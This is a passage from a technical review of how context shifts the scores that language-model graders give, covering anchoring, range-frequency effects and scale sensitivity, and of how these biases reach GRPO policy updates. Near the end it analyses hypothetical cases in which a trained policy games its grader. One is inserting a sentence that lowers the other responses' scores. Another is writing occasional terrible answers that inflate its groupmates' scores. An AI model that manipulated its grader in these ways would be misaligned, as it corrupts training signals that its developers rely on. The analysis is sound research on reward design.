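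Li and colleagues changed the reference text and its score together, so either could have caused the shift. Displaying the number 2 may have moved scores toward it, or the grader may have scored responses by their similarity to the 2-point reference, which is how a scored example is supposed to work.

### Do scores attract while texts repel?

These results seem to conflict with threshold priming, in which most of the graders gave lower scores to passages that followed excellent ones. One possible explanation is that graders shift their scores toward earlier scores they see, but away from the quality of earlier texts they see. A grader that reads only an earlier score would then show assimilation, and one that reads both texts and scores could shift in either direction.

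A simple model makes the hypothesis precise. Let ΔQ be a change in the average quality of the other texts in the prompt, and ΔD a change in the average score displayed for them, both measured on the grader's scale. The change in the target's score is

$$\Delta S = a\,\Delta D - b\,\Delta Q$$

where a is the strength of the attraction and b the strength of the repulsion. The hypothesis says that both are positive. If the displayed scores accurately reflect the texts, then ΔD = ΔQ and

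$$\Delta S = (a-b)\,\Delta Q$$

An experiment with accurate scores can therefore show only which effect is stronger. In the shortest threshold-priming prompts, the opening passages differed in quality by 3 points between conditions, and GPT-4's average score for the targets was 0.59 lower after the excellent ones. If GPT-4 scored the opening passages roughly as people had, a − b is about −0.2. An attraction of 0.5 and a repulsion of 0.7 would give that result, but so would no attraction and a repulsion of 0.2.

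| What the grader could read | Direction of the shift | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdict on the same text | Toward the verdict | Attraction, but possibly as a second opinion |
| Other texts with the grader's own scores (threshold priming) | Mostly away from the texts | b greater than a |
| Other items with correct yes-or-no verdicts | Probably away from the verdicts | b greater than a |
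| Reference answer with a score of 1 to 4 | Toward the score, in three graders | a greater than b, or matching to an example |
| Other texts without scores | Not tested | Would measure b |

The hypothesis fits all of these results, but this is weak support because a and b can take whatever values fit each experiment. The clearest evidence of attraction comes from verdicts on the text being graded. A grader might reasonably treat such a verdict as information about that text, and might not be attracted by a score for a different text.

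Two experiments on joint scoring nearly fill the gaps. Frohmann and colleagues hid all the scores but did not vary the quality of the texts. Xie and Alanwar's test with lowered verdicts is the right way to measure *a*, but their figures don't show the direction of the shift. Reanalysing their data to find that direction would be an easy first step.

A full test would have a grader score the same response after either good or weak texts, shown with high scores, low scores or no scores. When no scores are shown, the hypothesis predicts a lower score after good texts than after weak ones. With the texts held fixed, it predicts a higher score when the displayed scores are high.

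Even that result would have two possible explanations. If the prompt shows weak texts with scores of 9, the grader may raise its other scores because the examples imply a lenient scale. This would be a sensible use of the examples, whereas anchoring would pull scores toward a number that has nothing to do with the scale. An additional condition could display the same numbers as item labels, or state that a random generator produced them. If the scores still moved toward the numbers, learning the scale from the examples would be a much less likely explanation.

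## Tests of range, skew and response scale in language models

Context can change a language model's scores, but most rivals of range-frequency theory predict that too, so a test of the theory has to separate range from rank, for example by fixing the end points of the context and varying its skew. No published experiment on language models seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from ratings of money.

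### Money rated alone and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a simple game of chance. The models rated 20 wins and 20 losses from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Two of them, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5-nano, did this in three ways, with 30 runs of each:

- **Alone:** each outcome appeared in a fresh prompt.
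- **With earlier ratings visible:** outcomes appeared one at a time, below a record of the model's previous answers.
- **Together:** all 40 outcomes appeared in one prompt, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings.

Marks and Vollberg summarized the ratings with a power function,

$$v(x) = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where x is the amount and β is the fitted rating for £1. The exponent ρ describes the shape of the curve. At ρ = 1 the curve is a straight line, so ten times the money earns ten times the rating. At ρ = 0.2, ten times the money raises the rating by only about 60 percent.

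| Fitted exponent | Alone | Earlier ratings visible | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, wins | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5-nano, wins | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5-nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The exponent rose in the same order when the outcomes were changes in a stock's price, from 0.26–0.43 to 0.52–0.68 to 0.98–0.99. The joint prompt for the game told the models to treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario, but they evidently did not.

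Marks and Vollberg caution that the joint prompt also changed the answer format. Writing 40 numbers in a list might lead a model to spread them across the scale even if it did not compare the items. They therefore rely on the condition with earlier ratings visible, which still asked for one rating at a time. The exponent rose only part of the way in that condition, and individual runs varied from nearly straight lines to nearly flat steps.

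They also note that range-frequency theory generally predicts a straighter line for items judged as a set, but a closer calculation gives the theory less support. Half of the 20 wins were £2 or less, so a £2 win lies near the bottom of the range of wins but in the middle of their ranking. The frequency principle should therefore raise its rating well above the straight line. The table compares the theory's predictions for the full set of 40 outcomes with ratings calculated from the fitted curves.

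| | £2 win | £12 win |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, range only (w = 1) | 8 | 50 |
| Theory, equal weights (w = 0.5) | 16 | 50 |
| Theory, rank only (w = 0) | 24 | 50 |
| Kimi-K2.5, alone | 21 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5, together | 9 | 50 |
| GPT-5-nano, alone | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-5-nano, together | 3 | 18 |

Kimi's joint ratings closely match the range principle and show little influence of the frequency principle. The theory would give an exponent of about 0.7 for these amounts if the two principles had equal weight, and about 0.5 if only rank mattered. Kimi's exponents of 0.87 and 0.96 correspond to a range weight of at least 0.8, compared with about 0.5 in typical experiments on people.

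GPT-5-nano's ratings do not fit the theory at any weight. The theory predicts a rating near the top of the scale for the largest win, but the model gave it only 18. It may have copied some of the amounts as its ratings. Answering 2 for £2 and 12 for £12 produces a perfectly straight line without any comparison between amounts. Marks and Vollberg's quality checks, including one for ratings that repeat the amount, flagged more than a negligible number of ratings only in this condition. Their general conclusions held when they removed the flagged ratings.

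The range principle applies to *perceived* value, but the predictions above assume that perceived value is proportional to money. If the steeply curved ratings of amounts rated alone reflect perceived value, a judge who used only the range principle would produce the same curve in a joint prompt. A simpler explanation is that the models worked out each amount as a share of £12. That is easy with money, but an essay has no number for a grader to rescale. The models were also rating feelings about money, so these results are weak evidence about how a model would grade text.

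### Relative value in earlier choice experiments

The idea that language models value options relative to those presented alongside them dates from at least early 2024. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) first had models choose between slot machines in fixed pairs. One pair paid about $15 and $18, and another about $21 and $24. Every prompt listed all earlier payouts. The models then chose between machines from different pairs.

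GPT-4 Turbo chose a machine that paid $21 over one that paid $18 in only 17 percent of cases. The $21 machine had originally been paired with a better machine, and the $18 machine with a worse one. When the choice was between the $18 machine and one that paid $33, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $33 machine 90 percent of the time, so its choices did not depend entirely on how each machine compared with the other in its original pair.

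The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the record stated how much more one machine had paid than its partner, GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine only 3 percent of the time. When the prompt first asked it to estimate each machine's winnings in dollars, it chose that machine 97 percent of the time. In another version, the models rated their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7, and those ratings also favoured machines that were the better of their pair. Estimating an amount seems to have led the model to use information already in the prompt.

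The same researchers extended the work to five tasks and four models in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024). They described the value of a payout as a weighted average of its position in the range of all payouts so far and its position in the range of the current round. The weight on the current round averaged 0.13 with an ordinary record and 0.26 when the record stated the comparisons. This weight is not the w of range-frequency theory, because neither part of the average measures rank.

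The experiments also could not have distinguished the effects of range from those of rank. With two machines, the range value and the frequency value are both 1 for the better machine and both 0 for the worse one. One task also had groups of three, but the middle machine's average payout was exactly halfway between those of the other two, so both of its values were 0.5.

### Varying the range or the balance of examples

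Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, did vary the range and found assimilation. They had nine models estimate magnitudes such as the position of a marker on a line or the ratio of two lengths. Each task had three sessions with overlapping ranges, and the model could see its earlier trials. The values were spread evenly within each range, so skew did not vary.

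In one of the line-ratio experiments, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates moved toward the centre of the range. Ma and colleagues describe this as a weighted average of the new observation and an expectation based on the session. If the expectation has a weight of 0.2, the estimate for a marker at 0.50 is 0.46 in a session centred on 0.30 and 0.54 in one centred on 0.70. Range-frequency theory predicts the opposite for ratings, with the marker rated higher in the first session, where it is near the top of the range, than in the second, where it is near the bottom.

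The two results need not conflict, because the models were estimating rather than rating. The position of a point on a line has a correct value, and an uncertain observer makes smaller errors on average by shifting its estimates toward typical values. A 10-point rating scale has no fixed unit, so a grader can adjust the whole scale to suit the items. It's unclear which kind of judgment grading resembles more, though a detailed rubric may make it closer to estimation.

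*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) is the closest to a test of skew, though it varied the share of "yes" verdicts among the examples in a judge's prompt rather than the quality of the responses around a target. The judge graded a fixed sample of 200 answers from each of two video question-answering datasets. When 25 or 50 percent of the example verdicts were "yes", its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus. When 75 percent were "yes", it accepted 86 percent of answers in one dataset, 29.5 points above the consensus, and 83 percent in the other, 19.5 points above.

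The frequency principle predicts fewer acceptances after many good examples, so this result also goes in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. But each dataset had only one set of examples in which 75 percent of the verdicts were "yes", and something else about those examples may have made the judge lenient. The judge may also have inferred a lenient standard from the verdicts.

### Sensitivity to the response scale

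A grader may also react to the response scale, the set of scores it is allowed to give. This differs from a range effect because the scale is part of the instructions and can change a score even when the grader reads only one response. The scale can cause a grader shift only if it changes during training, for example when the rubric is rewritten.

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models score the coherence of news summaries on four scales with five points each. A good grader should order the summaries equally well on all of them. The remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family as an assistant. Both models assign probabilities to each possible score, and the program chooses the score with the highest value of

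$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If both models favour the same number out of habit, the subtraction reduces its advantage. Suppose the main model gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.5 and a score of 3 a probability of 0.3, while the assistant gives them 0.7 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the corrected values are about −0.5 and −0.1, so the program chooses 3.

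The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings before and after this correction. The assistant model had 1 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B and 3 billion for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Scale | Llama | Llama, corrected | Qwen | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

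For Qwen, the average correlation rose from 0.392 to 0.438, a relative gain of 11.7 percent. Almost all of the gain came from the two unusual scales. Llama improved on two scales and did slightly worse on the others. With a 7-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen's correlation on the 1-to-5 scale dropped to 0.28, perhaps because the larger assistant shared the main model's accurate judgments as well as its biases. The method requires access to both models' probabilities.

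*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen numerical scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 1000, −5 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on every scale, and the researchers converted all scores to a range from 0 to 100. On the other twelve scales, 14.2 percent of scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7 percent by more than 20. The share differing by more than 10 points was highest on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, at 24 percent.

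Scores were more sensitive on tasks that require more judgment. On four sets of open-ended or instruction-following tasks, an average of 19.9 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8 percent on four sets of mathematics, science and programming problems.

The largest changes occurred on scales whose upper limits were not round numbers. When scores from a 6.2-to-7.2 scale were converted to a 0-to-100 scale, 81.5 percent differed by more than 10 points from the scores given directly on the 0-to-100 scale. GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, apparently because it tends to give round numbers, and 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0-to-5 scale, it gave the maximum in 78.9 percent of cases. The model's assessment of the answers may therefore have changed much less than the converted scores did.

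Telling the grader to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped, but much more on some tasks than on others. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, it reduced the share of score differences above 10 points from 64.8 to 3.2 percent for mathematics problems, and from 97.1 to 71.6 percent for difficult open-ended prompts. Results also varied greatly between graders. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 scales on mathematics and science questions, 5.3 percent of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's.

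In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a scale from −3 to 3 worked well for sentiment but badly for toxicity. On toxicity, 73 percent of the judge setups that used it had an average bias of more than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 20 percent for a scale from 1 to 7 and 13 percent for one from 0 to 1. Negative numbers naturally express negative sentiment, but it is hard to say what negative toxicity would be.

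Smaller changes to the instructions usually matter less. In their work on scored reference answers, Li and colleagues also varied the score labels and the order of the rubric. Neither change fundamentally altered the distribution of scores, except for the small model Qwen3-8B.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) found that coarser response scales made models much less likely to repeat a percentage from the prompt when they estimated a probability, but also made the estimates less accurate. A coarser scale is therefore not a general solution. Jhang leaves open whether the models relied less on the displayed number or couldn't express it on the coarser scale.

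### An experiment to separate range from rank

A decisive experiment would keep the response scale and answer format fixed and change only the other responses scored alongside a given response. In the following design, the grader sees groups of nine responses to the same question and scores each group jointly, giving each response a score from 1 to 10.

Every group contains three target responses, of quality 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The worst response has quality 2, and the best has quality 6 in the narrow range and 10 in the wide one. The other four responses are fillers that set the skew. They are all slightly better than the worst response in a positively skewed group, and slightly worse than the best in a negatively skewed one. All responses should be of similar length, so that length doesn't reveal quality.

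The grader first scores every response alone in many fresh prompts. These scores are the control and an estimate of perceived quality. Because graders favour certain numbers, the experimenter should also estimate quality from pairwise choices and check that the two estimates agree. The grader scores the targets alone again at the end, in case the supplier has changed the model.

The program presents each group in nine orders so that every response appears once in each position. This is necessary because order caused most of the changed decisions in random batches.

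If the grader compares responses only within the group, range-frequency theory predicts these scores for the target of quality 4:

| Best response | Fillers | Range value | Frequency value | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Worse than targets | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | Better than targets | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | Worse than targets | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
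| 10 | Better than targets | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Real graders probably also have standards of their own. Let c be the share of the score that depends on the group, from 0 for a separable grader to 1 for one that only compares. Let D_R be the average drop in the target's score when the range widens, and D_F the average drop when the fillers change from worse to better. The theory then gives

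$$D_R = 9cw \times 0.25, \qquad D_F = 9c(1-w) \times 0.5$$

and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$w = \frac{2D_R}{2D_R + D_F}, \qquad c = \frac{4D_R + 2D_F}{9}$$

For example, drops of 0.6 and 0.9 points would mean that w is about 0.57 and c about 0.47. The estimate of w doesn't depend on how strong the grader's own standards are, because c cancels out. The same w and c should also predict the scores of the other two targets, which provides a check.

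Lower target scores in both comparisons would not rule out adaptation-level theory, because the group's average quality rises in both. To separate the theories, a fifth context keeps the best response at 10 but lowers the four better fillers from a quality of about 9 to about 5. These fillers still outrank the targets, so range-frequency theory predicts no change in the targets' scores, while any theory that compares items with the average predicts higher scores.

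A second version of the experiment tests for anchoring by removing the earlier scores. The grader reads all nine responses but scores only one target, so any remaining effect must come from the texts.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores drop when the range widens and when better fillers replace worse ones, but stay the same in the fifth context | Range-frequency theory, with w between 0 and 1 |
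| Scores drop only when better fillers replace worse ones | Pure rank (w = 0) |
| Scores drop only when the range widens | Pure range (w = 1) |
| Both drops occur, and scores rise in the fifth context | Comparison with the average |
| Scores rise after high displayed scores, but not when no scores are visible | Anchoring |
| Scores stay within a small margin, such as 0.2 points, in both versions | No meaningful context effect |

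With 50 questions, five contexts and nine orders, each version would need 2,250 joint gradings per grader if the second version scored only the middle target. This is affordable, since Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on model access for both of their studies, although full responses would cost more to process than their short descriptions of money. Using many questions matters more than repeating the same few, because earlier experiments found that context effects vary widely across queries and texts.

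Equal scores in the first version alone would not show that context has no effect, because attraction to earlier scores could cancel out contrast with the texts.

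## What a context-dependent score does to the policy update

GRPO compares each score with the others in its response group, so some distortions cancel out before they reach the policy, while others change which responses the policy learns to write. Several papers prove general results about these effects. Applying those results to a grader that follows range-frequency theory gives hypothetical calculations, which no published training run seems to have tested.

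### Distortions that cancel

Suppose the context changes every score in a group from r to ar + b, with the same positive a and the same b for each response. The mean becomes a times the old mean plus b, and the standard deviation becomes a times the old one. The advantage stays the same:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\,\text{mean} + b)}{a\,\text{std}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

*ViRA* (2026) proves that the update stays the same even when a and b differ from group to group. A grader can therefore mark a whole group one point lower, or spread its scores twice as widely, without changing the update.

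A pure range grader (w = 1) changes scores in exactly this way, because the worst response and the range are the same for the whole group. Its scores therefore give the same advantages as the qualities themselves.

Simple contrast with the average also cancels. Suppose the grader subtracts from each response's quality a fraction k of the average quality of the other G − 1 responses. The score is

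$$q_i - k\,\frac{G\bar q - q_i}{G-1} = \left(1+\frac{k}{G-1}\right) q_i - \frac{kG}{G-1}\,\bar q$$

which is again a multiple of quality plus a constant for the group. With k = 0.2 and eight responses, the differences between scores grow by about 3 percent, and the division removes even that. A response can thus lose many points by appearing among better ones without any effect on the policy.

The result depends on how the training program normalizes the scores.

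| Change to the scores in one group | Group mean and standard deviation | Group mean only | Historical mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same constant added to each | Cancels | Cancels | Adds noise |
| Each multiplied by the same factor | Cancels | Changes the group's weight | Changes the group's weight and adds noise |
| Different changes to different responses | Remains | Remains | Remains |

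If the program subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, a range grader still magnifies small differences. Suppose one group has qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another has 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. With a separable grader, the best response scores 0.3 above the mean in the first group and 0.01 above it in the second. With a range grader, it scores 0.5 above the mean in both. A developer who turns off the division to avoid inflating trivial differences therefore still gets inflated differences from the grader. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch wouldn't help, because the grader stretches each group by a different factor.

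Dividing by the group's own standard deviation also gives each prompt a weight that depends on the sampled responses, so the expected update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). *ViRA* proves that the squared advantages average exactly 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal. If eleven responses tie and a twelfth scores lower by any amount, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.3 and the others get +0.3. A tiny context effect on one response can therefore cause a full-sized update when the rest of the group is tied.

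Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this the illusory advantage. In their work on image generators, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. They attribute this to dividing nearly equal scores by a small standard deviation. They replace each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. The squared advantages still average 1 after the division, so switching to win rates can't make the whole update smaller. It may still help if the comparisons order the images more reliably than the scores did.

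### When a common shift stops being common

A limited response scale can make a uniform shift in scores uneven. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 10 out of 10, and a more lenient context would add one point to each. The best response is already at the maximum, so the new scores are 8, 9 and 10. The middle response's advantage rises from −0.27 to 0.

A pass-or-fail grader has a similar problem, because a change in strictness affects only the responses near the cutoff. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the advantages when a share ρ of responses passes:

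$$A_{\text{pass}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If the grader becomes more lenient and the pass rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, the advantage of a pass falls from 1 to 0.33 and the advantage of a failure falls from −1 to −3. The average absolute advantage drops from 1 to 0.6.

Cancellation also fails when the grader's score is only part of the reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling one of two summed rewards can reverse which response GRPO prefers. For example, suppose one response has quality 0.70 and a brevity bonus of 0.1, and another has quality 0.72 and no bonus. With a separable grader, the first has the higher total reward, 0.80 to 0.72. A range grader given only these two responses scores them 0 and 1, so the second has the higher total, 1 to 0.1.

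In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward each response for the number of groupmates it beats, multiplied by a constant. Performance was stable for constants between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined above 1. They suggest that large constants amplify noise and destabilize the normalization, but they also prove that such a constant cancels out. A likelier cause is the separate reward of 1 they gave for correct formatting when the policy reasoned before answering. In a group of eight, beating every groupmate earns 0.7 if the constant is 0.1 but 7 if it is 1, which leaves the formatting reward with little influence.

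### A worked group

The frequency value doesn't cancel, because it is not a linear function of quality. When no responses tie, it equals the within-group win rate, and its mean is always 0.5. Niu and colleagues use this value as the reward for tasks without an answer key.

For example, four responses with qualities 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.90 have range values of 0, 0.07, 0.13 and 1, and frequency values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A grader with w = 0.5 scores each response as the average of its two values.

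| Quality | Score J at w = 0.5 | Advantage from quality | Advantage from J | Advantage from rank alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0 | −0.74 | −1.07 | −1.34 |
| 0.62 | 0.2 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.41 | 0.00 | +0.45 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | +1.72 | +1.60 | +1.34 |

The order of the responses is the same in every column, but the program discourages the third response under the first set of advantages, ignores it under the second and encourages it under the third. The distance of a score from the group's mean explains why:

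$$J_i - \bar J = w\,\frac{S_i - \bar S}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}} + (1-w)\left(F_i - 0.5\right)$$

The first term compares a response with the mean quality, and the second compares it with the middle rank. The third response is below the mean of 0.69 but in the upper half of the ranking. At a range weight of w = 0.5, the two terms are −0.083 and +0.083, so they cancel. With any smaller w, the response would get a positive advantage.

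The opposite happens in a group with one very poor response. If the qualities are 0.10, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, the response of quality 0.36 is above the mean but in the lower half of the ranking, and its advantage falls from +0.41 to 0. Context therefore matters most for responses between the mean and the median, which are further apart in skewed groups.

Whether this distortion does harm depends on why the score is unusual. Niu and colleagues argue that one extreme score can move the mean and distort the advantages of the other responses. Ranks limit that influence, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The frequency value reduces the damage if the grader gave 0.90 by mistake, but understates the response's superiority if it really is that good.

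In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues say that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in quality. Win counts within one group do not always meet this standard, although the paper argues that win counts do because a much better response beats more competitors. If the verdicts are consistent, the counts are evenly spaced, so the step in quality from 0.62 to 0.64 raises the reward as much as the step from 0.64 to 0.90.

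Averaging over many groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because the difference between two responses' average win rates is then the share of the policy's output whose quality lies between theirs. A small improvement in quality can therefore raise the average win rate more than a large one, if it moves the response past more of the policy's other responses.

As in the example of the three jokes, a change in one response's score also changes the other responses' advantages. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much such changes affect the weight update. They kept groups of eight responses fixed, scored each group twice with the same grader, and compared the updates the two sets of scores would produce.

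The update is a sum of one direction for each response, weighted by that response's advantage. Those directions depend on the policy's current weights, so similar changes in the advantages could produce very different changes in the update. Some pairs of updates pointed in broadly opposite directions. In a later comparison where the program dropped groups at random, this happened in about 15 percent of the accepted groups. These changes in score came from the grader's own randomness rather than a change of context, but the update is computed from the scores in the same way in both cases.

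### Rewards that depend on the group

A single group gives only one set of advantages, so working out what the policy learns on average requires considering all the groups a response could appear in. Subtracting the group's mean is normally harmless to that average because a response doesn't influence its groupmates' scores, but it may influence them when the grader scores the responses jointly.

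Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove what follows. For each response y they define two quantities. Its own value, own(y), is the average reward that y receives over random groupmates. Its externality, ext(y), is the average total reward that those groupmates receive when y is in the group. Apart from a positive factor that only changes the step size, the expected update is

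$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\text{own}(y) + \alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\right)\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

where ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more probable. To increase the group's average reward, α must be 1. Training without a group baseline gives α = 0, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives

$$\alpha = -\frac{1}{G-1}$$

The minus sign comes from the baseline. Subtracting the group's mean reward is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the other responses. A response is therefore reinforced less when the others' rewards rise and more when they fall. With a separable grader, ext(y) is the same for every y. A constant doesn't change the expected update, because a policy can't make all responses more probable at once.

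The theorem assumes that the policy draws the responses independently and that the reward rule stays fixed while the policy generates the group. It also assumes that a response's reward may depend on which other responses are in the group, but not on their order. Order effects in joint scoring break this last assumption for any fixed order. If the program shuffles each group at random, the average score over all orders does not depend on any particular order, so the theorem applies to that average.

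The effect is easiest to see with a diversity reward. Suppose two answers both have quality 0.8 and each earns a bonus for differing from the other. If they differ, each gets 2.4, and if they are copies, each gets 0.8. GRPO subtracts the mean in both cases, so all the advantages are zero and the bonus has no effect. For any symmetric bonus based on pairs, GRPO keeps a fraction

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

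of the intended weight. That is nothing for two responses, a third for four and three sevenths for eight.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen3.5-9B. In one experiment, the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward encouraged it to match that country's real distribution of answers. The test used 510 questions that were not in the training data. The table shows the squared error after 200 training steps, compared with about 0.20 before training.

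| Method | 2 responses per question | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No group baseline | 0.13 | – | – |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

When GRPO used two responses per question, the model settled almost entirely on one answer to each question and ended much further from public opinion than the untrained model. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference with two responses (0.51) and slightly increased the error with four (0.21).

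Team-GRPO is the correction that Gao and colleagues propose. It sets α to 1 by crediting each response with its effect on the whole group:

$$A_k = R(\text{group}) - \frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without } k)$$

Here R is the total reward, recalculated for the smaller group after removing response k. The removed response can't affect the second term, so that term works as an ordinary baseline. Groups of two need a slightly different baseline, because a single remaining response has no other response to differ from.

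In an experiment on open-ended requests, the reward multiplied quality by a diversity bonus. The untrained model gave 4.3 distinct answers among ten samples. After training with two responses per request, the model gave 2.7 under GRPO and 4.6 under Team-GRPO. The quality of a single answer was higher under GRPO (9.0 compared with 8.5), as one would expect if the diversity bonus had no effect on GRPO's updates. Training with eight responses per request gave 3.5 distinct answers under GRPO and 4.6 under Team-GRPO.

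These experiments are strong evidence that a group-dependent reward affects the trained policy. But the researchers deliberately used formulas that made the reward depend on the group. They did not test a language model grader whose standard shifts unintentionally when it scores several responses in one prompt.

### What the theorem implies for joint grading

Win rates are a special case because their total is fixed. When one response's win rate rises, the combined win rate of the others in its group falls by the same amount, so ext(y) equals a constant minus own(y). GRPO then multiplies the win-rate signal by G/(G − 1), which is 1.33 for four responses and 1.14 for eight. Gao and colleagues describe this as harmless when the win rate is the only reward, since it changes only the step size. When the win rate is combined with another reward, it gets somewhat more weight than the developer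 intended.

Contrast generally makes a good response lower the other scores in its group, which raises its own advantage under GRPO. Ordinary contrast exaggerates real differences in quality, but a response could also lower the other scores in less desirable ways. Suppose it includes the sentence "any answer without dates is unreliable", and the grader takes 0.1 off each of the three other responses in the prompt. The group's mean falls by 0.075, so the response's advantage before division by the group's standard deviation rises by 0.075, even though its own score hasn't changed. If this happened regularly, GRPO would reinforce such sentences. No published experiment appears to have tested for this.

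Team-GRPO would remove this incentive, but it could create a worse one with a range-frequency grader. For example, a group might have qualities 0.10, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 and be scored jointly with w = 0.5.

| Quality | Score J | GRPO advantage without division | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.62 | +0.46 |
| 0.82 | 0.64 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| 0.84 | 0.82 | +0.21 | +0.16 |
| 0.86 | 1.00 | +0.38 | +0.15 |

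Team-GRPO reinforces the dreadful response most. That response stretches the range, which pushes the other three scores close to the top of the scale and raises the group's total from 1.5 for three responses to 2.46 for four. A policy trained this way could learn to write an occasional terrible answer because it raises the scores of the others.

Gao and colleagues argue that a designer may want α to be 1 or 0 but never negative. α = 1 makes sense for diversity because the designer cares about the whole set of answers. A designer who wants good individual answers has no reason to reward a response for making the grader more lenient toward other responses. They also give an estimator for α = 0, which compares a response's score with the scores its groupmates would have received without it. In this example, it gives the dreadful response −0.5.

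Both corrections require many more grader calls in joint scoring, because a grader that reads the whole group has to score the group again with each response left out. A group of eight needs nine calls instead of one. When a reward uses pairwise distances, the program can recalculate the reward from distances it already has.

### Shifts during training

Scores from different training steps never appear in the same GRPO group, so if a rewritten rubric lowers every score by 0.1 halfway through training, the average reward in the log drops but the advantages stay the same. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that learn to cooperate. Shifting and rescaling the rewards differently in every epoch doesn't change the normalized updates.

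By contrast, a shift that affects only some responses can reverse the signs of the advantages. Suppose a group contains two long answers that score 0.80 and two short ones that score 0.75. The long answers have an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. If the grader later takes 0.1 off long answers only, they score 0.70 and the signs reverse. The average reward falls by 0.05, less than in the harmless case.

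A change in the average score is therefore a poor guide to what happens in the update. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) concludes that the same judge gave different verdicts on outputs of similar quality during a training run for software that shows clothes on a person's photograph. The judge failed 14 percent of rubric items early on, 3 percent around step 40 and 19 percent at the end. But the outputs were not identical, so confirming that the judge had shifted would require regrading saved outputs. Even a real shift would have left the advantages unchanged if it had moved all the scores in each group by the same amount.

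Some training programs compare scores with past averages instead of the current group of responses. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* does this separately for groups of users with different preferences. If all the scores suddenly shift by the same amount, all the advantages rise or fall until the averages adjust. This doesn't change the expected direction of the update, but it adds noise because the program encourages or discourages whichever responses it sampled.

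Niu and colleagues found that training became less stable and accuracy declined in the later stages when they compared correctness rewards with a fixed baseline of 0.5 instead of the group's mean. The rewards came from answer keys, so no grader shift was involved.

### A carry-over model of grader and policy

A grader that scores responses in a running conversation can carry the effect of one score into the next. A simple model is

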